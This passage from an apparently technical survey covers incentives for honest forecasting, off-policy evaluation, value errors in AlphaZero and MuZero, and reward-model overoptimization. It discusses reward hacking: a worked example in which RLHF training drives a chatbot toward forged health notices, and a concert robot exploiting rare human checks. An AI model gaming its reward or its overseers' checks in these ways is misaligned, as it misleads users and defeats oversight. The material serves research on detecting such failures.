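A partial exception arises when a single expert's forecast alone determines the decision. Some strictly proper arrangements then let the decision maker rule out an action after certain forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that these forecasts are isolated cases, each arbitrarily close to others after which every action has some chance of being chosen. They doubt that the exception has much practical use.

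Randomization isn't enough, because the forecasts still influence the probability of choosing each action. In an example from Chen and Kash, the decision maker picks between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success. The market's forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and a trader who believes both are right can still gain by changing both to 0.75.

The solution is to divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Let d be the probability that the decision maker takes a certain action, and let s be the average score that the forecast for it would earn if the decision maker always took it. The action contributes d × s to the expert's average payment. After the division, it contributes

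d × (s/d) = s.

The probability cancels, so the expert can't gain by influencing it. The average payment is now the sum of the scores for all the actions, as if the decision maker had taken all of them and scored each forecast separately. With a strictly proper score, the expert does best by reporting each forecast honestly. If d is zero for an action, the division is impossible, and that action contributes nothing to the payment.

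For example, suppose the operator sends the robot along B on 1 percent of trips and uses the Brier score. If every trip used B, an honest forecast of 0.6 for punctuality on B would score 0.76 on average, and a forecast of 0.2 would score 0.60. Without the division, the false forecast lowers the expert's average score by 0.0016 per trip. Dividing by 0.01 raises that difference to 0.16, the same as if the robot always drove B.

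Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. But if every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant divides each mark by the probability of grading that question, students have reason to prepare equally for all of them.

The payments become erratic as the probabilities shrink. At a 1 percent rate, each score for B counts 100 times, and at 0.01 percent it counts 10,000 times. Hudson adds that people often can't credibly commit to taking an action they expect to be bad, and may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each action.

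### Several forecasters in competition

Hudson's alternative lets the decision maker always take the best action. It uses two or more forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. An easily predicted action raises everyone's score, so no forecaster gains by steering the decision maker toward it.

In one version, the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose two forecasters face the earlier choice between actions with success rates of 50 and 25 percent. If one forecasts 20 percent for the better action and the other honestly forecasts 50, the decision maker still takes the better action. The dishonest forecaster's score averages −0.92 and the honest one's −0.69, so the dishonest forecaster loses 0.22 and the honest one gains 0.22. Hudson proves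 that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasts for it are honest. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this.

The guarantee is still quasi-strict, since forecasts for untaken actions aren't scored. Competition does limit how wrong those forecasts can be. If one forecaster is badly wrong about an untaken action, a rival who knows this can exaggerate that action's merits until the decision maker takes it, and then outscore the first forecaster. Smaller errors go unpenalized. Hudson also describes a decision rule that seeks out actions on which the forecasters disagree, which strictly rewards honesty about every action. But it depends on every forecaster knowing the exact truth. If the forecasts are even slightly wrong, the rule picks actions almost at random.

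Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is the most serious limit for finding false beliefs. The scheme rewards forecasters for reporting what they know, so two copies of a model that share a mistaken belief about route B would submit the same forecast, tie at zero and have no reason to change it.

Hudson tested the scheme in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to influence the decision maker's choice. They became more accurate about the chosen actions, but their average accuracy over all actions rose early on and then fell sharply. Hudson's explanation is that training discouraged corrections that would make a poorly predicted action more likely to be chosen. Models trained in competition improved on both measures. Because the decision maker chose partly at random, these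 experiments don't show what happens to forecasts for actions that nobody ever takes.

Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, extend the approach to the level of detail in a forecast. In their example, a decision maker must choose between keeping old software and deploying new software. The possible outcomes are exceeding the target, meeting it, a minor failure and a major failure, worth 10, 9, 5 and 0. The old software has an expected value of 7.6. There are two possible cases for the new software:

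| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software, case 1 | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |
| New software, case 2 | 75% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 7.75 |

Deploying is right only in case 2. If the forecast merges the two best outcomes, it gives the same 75 percent chance of at least meeting the target in both cases. The decision maker splits that 75 percent evenly between the two outcomes, and so keeps the old software in both cases. Running the old software will never reveal which case was true.

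Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can reliably get a single agent to choose the right level of detail. They solve this by paying a second agent to add detail that changes the decision. This can reveal information that the agents have and the decision maker lacks, but the model assumes both agents have the same beliefs, so an error they share would go uncorrected.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists the known ways around the original impossibility. They include randomization, zero-sum scoring, compensating experts for their stake in the decision, scoring forecasts against a proxy that doesn't depend on the decision, and looking for forecasts that remain correct after people act on them. Only randomization produces actual results for rejected options, though a proxy can sometimes substitute for those results. The other methods improve the incentive to report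 a belief without checking whether the belief is true.

### How much randomizing costs

The price of that evidence is easy to calculate for the robot. Suppose that the reward for a trip along B averages 7 with a standard deviation of 5, and that the operator wants to know the average with a standard error of 0.5. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tries, so this takes (5/0.5)² = 100 tries. Each one loses 3 units of reward on average compared with taking A. At 20 deliveries a day, the totals are:

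| Share of trips along B | Trips needed | Time needed | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 days | 300 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 days | 300 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 137 years | 300 |

Lowering the rate spreads the same total loss of 300 units over a longer period, and at the lowest rate the city will have changed long before the operator has an answer. In theory, the probability only has to be above zero, but in practice it has to be high enough to produce results in time.

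Large errors take fewer tries to find. The robot's estimate for B is 5 too low, and nine tries give a standard error of about 1.7, so the error would be about three standard errors in size. An error of 0.5 would need 900 tries to stand out as clearly. These figures are for one route in one kind of situation. If the values differ among 50 districts and the operator can't generalize from one to another, the operator needs 50 times as many tries.

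The loss from random testing also grows with the gap between the options. If a bad action loses 3,000 units instead of 3, then 100 tries lose 300,000. Random testing is therefore least practical for dangerous actions, even though an operator may badly need to know whether the system understands them. Hudson offers a partial remedy in which competing forecasters let the decision maker randomize only among acceptable actions. This strictly rewards honest forecasts for those actions and leaves out the catastrophic ones.

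### Records that someone else's choices produced

The same problem arises in *off-policy evaluation*, where an engineer judges a new policy from the logs of an old one. A standard method weights each logged result by the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy took B on 1 percent of trips and the new one would always take it. Each logged trip along B then has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and each trip along A has a weight of zero. In a log of 10,000 trips, the estimate for the new policy would depend only on the roughly 100 trips along B.

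This is the same division that makes experts honest, and it fails under the same condition. The method requires *overlap*, meaning that in each situation, the old policy gave a positive probability to every action the new policy might take there. If the old policy never took B, every possible value for B fits the log equally well. The engineer can estimate B's value with a model, but the conclusion then depends on that model, and the engineer can't use the log to check the model's estimate.

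Researchers speak of *selective labels* when past decisions determine which cases have a known result. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in bail decisions. A judge can learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases that defendant before trial. A judge who believes a harmless group is dangerous, and detains all of its members, will never see evidence against that belief. The judge's record could still look excellent if it is scored only by how many released defendants fail to return.

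In the bail case, the mistaken belief does change decisions, and it harms the people in jail. This score doesn't detect the mistake because it counts only failures after release. A broader measure could also count the harm of detention, but it still wouldn't show which detained people could safely have been released.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed the missing outcomes of detained defendants by using differences among judges. Some judges are more lenient than others, and courts often assign cases in a way that resembles chance. Lenient judges therefore release some defendants like those whom strict judges detain, and the outcomes of those releases help estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. This works only where judges differ. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the records contain no outcomes for that group.

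### Choices don't separate beliefs from values

To infer a system's beliefs from its choices, an evaluator must know the system's goal. One robot may avoid B because it underestimates the reward for driving it. Another may estimate that reward correctly but have a goal that penalizes hills, of which B has many. Both robots choose A and produce the same log.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves an exact version of this equivalence. Suppose one agent is certain a coin will land tails, and another knows the coin is fair but receives the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads, whatever the agent has done. Both will bet on tails at any odds, because the first thinks heads is impossible and the second can't change its reward if the coin lands heads.

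The general proof is short. Let z be the true probability of some event, c the agent's fixed reward if it happens, and V the reward that a given policy is expected to earn if it doesn't. The indifferent agent's expected reward is

z × c + (1 − z) × V.

The agent can't influence z, and c is constant, so it chooses the policy with the highest V. An agent that considers the event impossible expects exactly V and chooses the same policy. The equivalence requires that neither agent can affect the probability of the event, and that the event isn't certain.

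Armstrong and O'Rourke call this behavior *effective disbelief* and propose it as a safety method. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later earns rewards for selling drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks the age of one visitor in a hundred and penalizes the robot for mistakes. Because checks are so rare, the robot earns the most by giving everyone a wristband. The designers can fix this by setting its reward to zero whenever no human checks. The robot then gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough, as if it were sure a human would check every visitor.

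An observer could easily conclude that this robot has a false belief about how often humans check, when it actually knows the correct rate. The observer could also make the opposite mistake, because a robot with the false belief would look like one with accurate beliefs and a modified reward. Choices made under many different goals can help distinguish the two cases, as a later section explains, but a record of choices under one unknown goal can't.

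### What outcome scores do establish

If the evaluator knows the goal and knows that the robot makes greedy choices, the evaluator can infer from the log that the robot rates B and C no higher than A, but not how much lower it rates them.

Outcome scores are much more informative about performance. Suppose rewards on A also have a standard deviation of 5 and the robot averages 10 over 400 independent trips. The standard error is 5/20 = 0.25, so the robot's true average under those conditions is probably between 9.5 and 10.5. This conclusion needs no assumptions about what the robot believes or wants. It holds whether the robot has accurate estimates, has false ones, or has none and just follows the instruction "take A".

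The conclusion applies to the distribution of situations in the test. A fleet manager who will use the robots on the same routes in the same conditions can rely on the average and has no reason to pay more for the robot with accurate beliefs.

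## What do game-playing and reinforcement-learning systems get wrong about moves they do not make?

Finding an inert false belief requires ground truth about the options a system rejected, and small board games provide it. A computer can follow every continuation of tic-tac-toe to determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Each move leads to one known position, so an estimate of that position's value is also an estimate of the move's action value.

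In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) examined AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. They trained it on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, and it played optimally in 1,000 test matches against a perfect opponent. They then compared its value estimate with the true value in every legal position. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so the squared error can be as large as 4.

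Many of the estimates were badly wrong. Some errors were above 1, which can happen only if AlphaZero predicts a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. Some of these were above 3.5, which for a won position means an estimate below −0.87. About 4 percent of positions had errors above 3. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training.

These large errors were strictly inert in the test matches. When both sides play tic-tac-toe perfectly, every position that arises is a draw, and the error on a drawn position cannot exceed 1. The matches therefore contained none of the positions that AlphaZero misjudged most.

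### How search hides the errors

AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network's policy output gives each move a probability, and its value output predicts the result of the game. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then tries out sequences of moves, 25 per turn in the tic-tac-toe experiment. At each step of a sequence, it follows the move with the highest score

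Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the move's probability from the policy output, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant set to 2. AlphaZero then favors the move the search tried most often.

Suppose the policy output gives one move a probability of 0.95 and another 0.02, and that Q is 0 for both. After 24 tries of the first move, its score is 2 × 0.95 × 4.9 / 25 = 0.37. The second move, still untried, scores 2 × 0.02 × 4.9 = 0.20. The search therefore uses its last try on the first move, and the network never evaluates the position after the second. Whether it would value that position at 1 or at −1 has no effect on the choice.

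Search also corrects some of the errors it encounters. When a sequence of moves in the search reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero uses the actual result instead of the network's prediction.

Training pushes the value output toward the final result of each game and the policy output toward the moves that the search tried most, but it doesn't force the two outputs to agree. A network can therefore put most of its probability on a winning move and still predict a loss, and Grupen and colleagues found many such cases.

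### Measuring and reducing the disagreement

To measure this disagreement, Grupen and colleagues built a second policy from the value output. It looks one move ahead and gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the estimated value of the resulting position. They then calculated the KL divergence between AlphaZero's usual policy and this one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

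However, the measure isn't zero even when the values are perfect. If one move wins and four lose, correct values give the winning move a probability of only 0.65, and a policy that always plays it has a divergence of 0.43. Part of any score therefore comes from the formula rather than a false belief. This may help explain why a version of AlphaZero trained from random legal positions had almost no large value errors but still had high disagreement.

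The proposed repair changes training in two ways. The program sometimes picks its move with the value-based policy, so that value errors affect which positions it visits. It also generates rotated, mirrored and color-swapped copies of each position, and trains on the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, the repair halved the disagreement, and 0.6 percent of positions still had errors above 3. The average error on positions outside the program's usual experience fell from 1.44 to 0.64.

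Checking every position is impractical in larger games, so for Connect Four and four-by-four tic-tac-toe, the researchers made AlphaZero play the move it rated worst at every turn. In 100,000 games of each, they found over 50,000 badly misjudged endgame positions in Connect Four and over 10,000 in tic-tac-toe. The repair reduced the average error on these positions from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four and from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe. Those reductions probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers had chosen positions where AlphaZero's errors were large. They don't report whether the errors made AlphaZero lose any games.

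### A world model that is accurate mainly on familiar actions

AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, learns a world model instead. The model converts the current situation into a set of numbers, predicts how an action would change them, and uses the result to predict a reward, a value and a policy. Training checks only those three predictions, so the model never has to predict what the next screen or board will look like.

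He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. None of the three environments involves chance, so running a sequence of actions gives its exact reward. Starting from situations the agents normally reached, the researchers tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two. They compared the total reward each agent's model predicted with the reward the environment gave.

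In all three environments, the models' errors grew as the sequence became less likely under the agent's own policy. The pattern seemed to get stronger with more training, possibly because the agents' behavior became less varied. The models also made some errors about the agents' usual behavior, and these grew with the number of steps predicted.

To find out whether the errors mattered, the researchers removed the policy and value outputs from the search, so that it relied on the world model alone. The unguided search did much worse in Cart Pole than the same search with a perfect model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the policy's guidance helped, partly because it kept the search on actions the model predicted well. Even then, searching with the learned model improved on the policy output only slightly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

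These errors were only partly inert. They did little harm while the policy kept the search on familiar actions, but they limited how much planning could improve the agent. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training inaccurately estimated the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent can't find a better policy by searching a model that underestimates that policy's value. This resembles a learning trap, although these agents eventually escaped it by collecting more experience.

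### The case for leaving such errors alone

A model of everything in an environment would be enormous, and most of it would be useless for making decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model should be accurate only where accuracy affects value. Planning methods repeatedly calculate

expected value of r + γ × v(next state),

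where r is the immediate reward, v is a function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in the set. Adding policies and functions rules out more models, until only a perfect one remains.

Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state, using a maze, a ball-catching game and Cart Pole. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

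A stronger guarantee followed a year later. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, prove that planning with a model gives an optimal policy if the model is right about the value of every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The argument is short:

1. Let M be the best deterministic policy according to the model, and let E be the best one in the real environment.
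2. The model rates M at least as highly as E.
3. The model is right about the value of both, so M really is at least as good as E.

Such a model can still be wrong about many things. In one of the paper's examples, a model of a grid world includes diagonal moves that the real environment does not allow, but it gives the correct value for every policy.

This is the best argument for tolerating errors, but it doesn't cover the delivery robot's mistake. The robot has three deterministic policies (always take A, always take B or always take C), and the guarantee requires correct values for all three. It therefore allows errors about the scenery on route B but not about the reward. The robot's false estimate of B is harmless because B really is worse than A, but the theorem gives no way to know that in advance.

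Leaving out even one policy can break the guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one. Including them all is rarely possible, because even an environment with 100 states and four actions in each has 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60. Grimm and colleagues also show that, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's training limits the model's error only for the policy it is currently following. When they added past policies to the training objective, the median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

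### Errors that lose games

Some of the errors found in more recent studies clearly affected results. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with those of exact solvers in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

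The researchers also trained a version with an extra objective that rewarded the moves the solver ranked best. They tested both versions in 60 full games of self-play, and then on positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game | Version | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
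| Connect Four | Solver-trained | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Solver-trained | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Solver-trained | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The standard version's errors were not inert. In Chomp, its first move gave up a winning position. But its low scores may partly reflect short training, since it trained on 14,000 games of Connect Four, compared with 7.5 million in the study by Grupen and colleagues.

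The solver-trained version on the 10 × 11 board comes closest to having inert errors. It made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. Those weaknesses did not affect its games against itself from the usual start, though a different opponent could reach such positions. The sample is small, so the true share of correct choices could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds to nine-tenths. The comparison also covers only moves, not value estimates, so it would not detect a false estimate that still led to a correct move.

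Kong and colleagues also found that self-play can teach false values. In Connect Four, the standard version was in a theoretically lost position 814 times and won 117 of those games, because its opponent, a copy of itself, also made mistakes. Training then labels the lost position as a win. The value estimate can therefore match the results of the program's own games but be wrong about perfect play, which is the solver's standard.

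### Trying out an agent's unchosen actions

Few realistic tasks have exact solvers, but researchers can sometimes copy the environment and try the alternatives. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent built on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, the agent did household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. Its training used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method in which a separately trained *critic* estimates the chance of success from each state the agent reaches.

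At randomly chosen points, the researchers ran each of the different actions the agent proposed in a copy of the environment, then let the agent finish the task three times from each resulting state. This gave 195 pairs of actions with different observed success rates. The critic ranked 57 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose with the gap between its two estimates, from 53 percent in the half of pairs with the smallest gaps to 71 percent in the quarter with the largest. The critic correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action led to success all three times and the other never did.

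Three attempts give only a rough estimate of an action's chance of success, so the 57 percent understates the critic's accuracy. Suppose two actions have true chances of 60 and 40 percent. When their observed success rates differ, the worse action has the higher rate about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect critic would score only about 75 percent on such pairs.

When the agent proposed four actions at each step and took the most common one, it completed 56.9 percent of tasks. When it instead took the action whose actual next state the critic rated highest, it completed 70.4 percent. The agent had therefore often proposed a better action than the one it took. The critic's ranking errors did not directly cause the lower completion rate, because the critic normally has no part in choosing actions.

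Gao and colleagues then trained with estimates for unexecuted actions, using a world model to predict what each action would lead to. With a similar amount of real experience, success rose from 63.5 to 87.5 percent in ALFWorld and from 39.3 to 52.9 percent in ScienceWorld, a harder set of simulated science tasks. The new method also executed some alternative actions. A control with those extra trials but no estimates reached 78.5 and 40.8 percent, so the estimates account for some of the gain in ALFWorld and most of it in ScienceWorld.

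One ScienceWorld task required the agent to select a nonliving thing and move it into a box. The agent was allowed to select the air, but air can't be moved into the box. Critics from three training runs estimated the chance of success at 3 to 34 percent after selecting the air and 54 to 80 percent after walking to the hallway. In real trials, selecting the air led to success in none of 24 attempts, while walking to the hallway led to success in 19 of 24.

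Estimates like these can become outdated as the agent changes. In one comparison, the researchers stopped updating the world model partway through training. Late in that run, the largest gaps between estimates pointed to the better action in only 53 to 64 percent of the pairs with different outcomes. When they kept updating the model, the figure was 88 to 93 percent.

### Training from varied starting positions

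AlphaZero's training makes some errors likely because every game begins from the same position. The program also deliberately varies its moves only near the start of a game, so it encounters few of the unusual positions that can arise later. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) addresses this with a method called Go-Exploit, which starts many training games from positions chosen at random from a stored set. The set is drawn from earlier games or from the search, and positions from the search include ones the program considered but never reached.

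In Connect Four and in Go on a 9 × 9 board, all versions of Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions than standard AlphaZero, particularly late in the game, and predicted game results more accurately. For positions that came up in the search, the best version reduced the average squared error from 0.161 to 0.108 in Connect Four and from 0.244 to 0.165 in Go. These errors compare predictions with the results of the program's own games, so they don't show how close the values are to perfect play.

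The versions of Go-Exploit had better estimates and also played better. By the end of training, they scored 59 to 64 percent against standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64 to 67 percent in Go. This suggests that some of the standard program's errors had been making it lose games, or at least slowing its learning. The method may also have helped in other ways. Games that start from later positions are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many in the same amount of training, and each one gave the value output a new result to learn from.

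In tic-tac-toe, a program can start from each legal position often enough to learn its value, which is how the random-start version of AlphaZero eliminated nearly all its large errors. Larger games have far too many positions for this. Go-Exploit chooses its starting positions from those its own play or search has already found, so it can still miss positions that neither reaches, including ones an opponent might deliberately steer the game into.

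## What do reward models get wrong about answers that are never produced?

Reward models have the same weakness as AlphaZero's value output. Developers train them on answers that a language model tends to write, so their scores can be badly wrong for answers it almost never writes.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers sample pairs of answers to the same prompt from a starting model, people pick the better answer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

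1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Scores of 8 and 6 for two answers predict that people will prefer the first 88 percent of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal as

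average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(a) − β × ln(new probability / starting probability) to be the same for every answer, so each answer's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × e^(r(a)/β).

Adding 100 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, because they depend only on the differences between scores. It doesn't change the probabilities of the answers either, because the extra factor e^(100/β) cancels when they are rescaled to add up to 1. A score of 9 is therefore neither true nor false by itself. Only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt can be wrong, so those differences are the reward model's beliefs.

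### One bad answer in a million

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a medicine's side effects. It might give a thorough answer, a brief one, a vague one or, very rarely, a forged notice from a health agency.

| Answer | True quality | Score | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 8 | 8 | about 0.7 |
| Brief | 6 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Vague | 3 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Forged | 1 | 9 | 0.000001 |

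The reward model scores every answer correctly except the forgery, which it gives a 9. A random pair of answers includes a forgery about twice in a million times, so a test on 10,000 pairs has a 98 percent chance of finding no mistakes. A training set of 100,000 comparisons has an 82 percent chance of containing no forgery, in which case nothing in the data contradicts the score of 9.

Under the best penalized policy, the ratio of forged to thorough answers is

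(0.000001 / 0.7) × e^((9 − 8)/β).

At β = 0.1, the exponential is e^10, or about 22,000, and the ratio is 0.03. At β = 0.05, it is e^20, or about 485 million, and the ratio is about 700. Halving β squares the exponential, which is why the change is so abrupt.

| Penalty β | Share of forged answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0001% | 7.37 | 7.37 |
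| 1 | 0.0004% | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 8.03 | 7.79 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 9.00 | 1.01 |

Down to β = 0.2, the error has almost no effect, and training improves the answers as the developers intended. Below 0.2, the average score keeps rising while the true quality collapses.

Another way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. It returns a forgery whenever at least one of the n answers is forged, which has probability 1 − 0.999999^n. For n = 16, that is 16 in a million. The probability reaches 3 percent, the rate for the β = 0.1 policy, at an n of about 31,000. It is 63 percent at a million samples and reaches 99.9 percent, the rate for the β = 0.05 policy, at about 6.5 million. Best-of-n can look safe at any n that is practical for developers, even if training against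 the same reward model would fail.

### Good answers with low scores

The opposite error is harder to find. Suppose one in 100,000 of the starting model's answers includes a question about which other medicines the person takes. That answer is the best possible one, with a true quality of 10, but the reward model scores it 2.

Training makes this response rarer. Its share falls to about 3 in 100 million at β = 1 and to below one in 10^30 at β = 0.1. Best-of-n would return it only if all n samples were of this kind, since every other answer scores at least 3. Stronger optimization eventually makes the forgery so common that anyone can see it, but it makes the better response even rarer. The low score is therefore a learning trap, which leaves the developers with a quality of 8 when 10 is available.

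### Why low test error does not bound regret

Suppose the measured average squared error over the starting model's answers is ε. An answer with starting probability p contributes p times its own squared error to that average, so its error can be as large as √(ε/p). In the example, ε is 0.000001 × 8² = 0.000064. With that average, the thorough answer's score can be off by at most 0.01, but the forgery's score can be off by 8.

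Limiting how far the policy moves restores a bound on the average error. If training makes no answer more than C times as likely as before, the average error under the new policy is at most C times the average error under the starting model, which is 0.000001 × 8 = 0.000008 here. At β = 0.1, the forgery becomes about 30,500 times as likely, so the bound is 0.24, which equals the gap between the average score and the true quality. At β = 0.05, C is nearly a million and the bound is 8, which is too loose to be useful.

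Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze this problem for a small neural network learning which feature of an answer determines its quality. They also conclude that a small error on the starting model's answers doesn't by itself guarantee a good trained policy. They propose giving highly rated examples extra weight when fitting the reward model. With this weighting, their bounds give a range of acceptable values for β, because lowering β favors better answers but also amplifies the remaining errors. The range is narrower when the weights come from an imperfect earlier reward model.

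A more pessimistic theorem concerns how much information a reward model needs to be safe to optimize without limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a learned reward for outcomes. They prove that reaching a given level of safety requires at least

(1 / attainability) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Attainability is the best chance such an agent has, on average across environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows with the gap between the required level of safety and the result of optimizing an unrelated reward. For illustration, suppose the required level is 0.5, optimizing an unrelated reward gives about 0.01, and attainability is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits.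 One comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

This result assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would often be just as large. Actual reward models do generalize to new prompts, so the theorem probably overstates the need for data on ordinary questions. It is much less clear how well they generalize to extreme outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about the true reward can improve results if the optimization is weak enough, as in the upper rows of the table above.

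### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a language model's answers rises and then falls as the model is optimized against a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones.

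With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true reward from best-of-n followed

d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed d × (a − b × ln d). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

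Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then answers with higher scores are still better on average, though the true reward rises more slowly than the score. A decline requires some other kind of error, such as high scores for unusual bad answers. But even at n = 60,000, best-of-n would return the one-in-a-million forgery only 6 percent of the time, so experiments like this mostly reveal errors about more common answers.

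Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

The effect of the amount of data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities. The argument for the data limit is simple:

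1. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M different answers.
2. The data carry no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is just the average.
3. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected advantage of the best of 2M random answers, which is at most √(2 × ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations.

This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 percent.

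This suggests letting the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of M. A policy that always gives an answer with starting probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p), so a limit of ln(M) is enough to reach answers with a probability of about 1/M, roughly the rarest that M comparisons would include. But KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay well within the limit while a small share of its answers are very bad. The β = 0.1 policy has a divergence of only 0.63, even though 3 percent of its answers are forgeries.

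To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as ground truth and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by that model. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the peak gain. For the smallest reward models, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, the plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line explained only 57 percent. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore clearer than the evidence for the exact formula.

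### What accuracy scores predict

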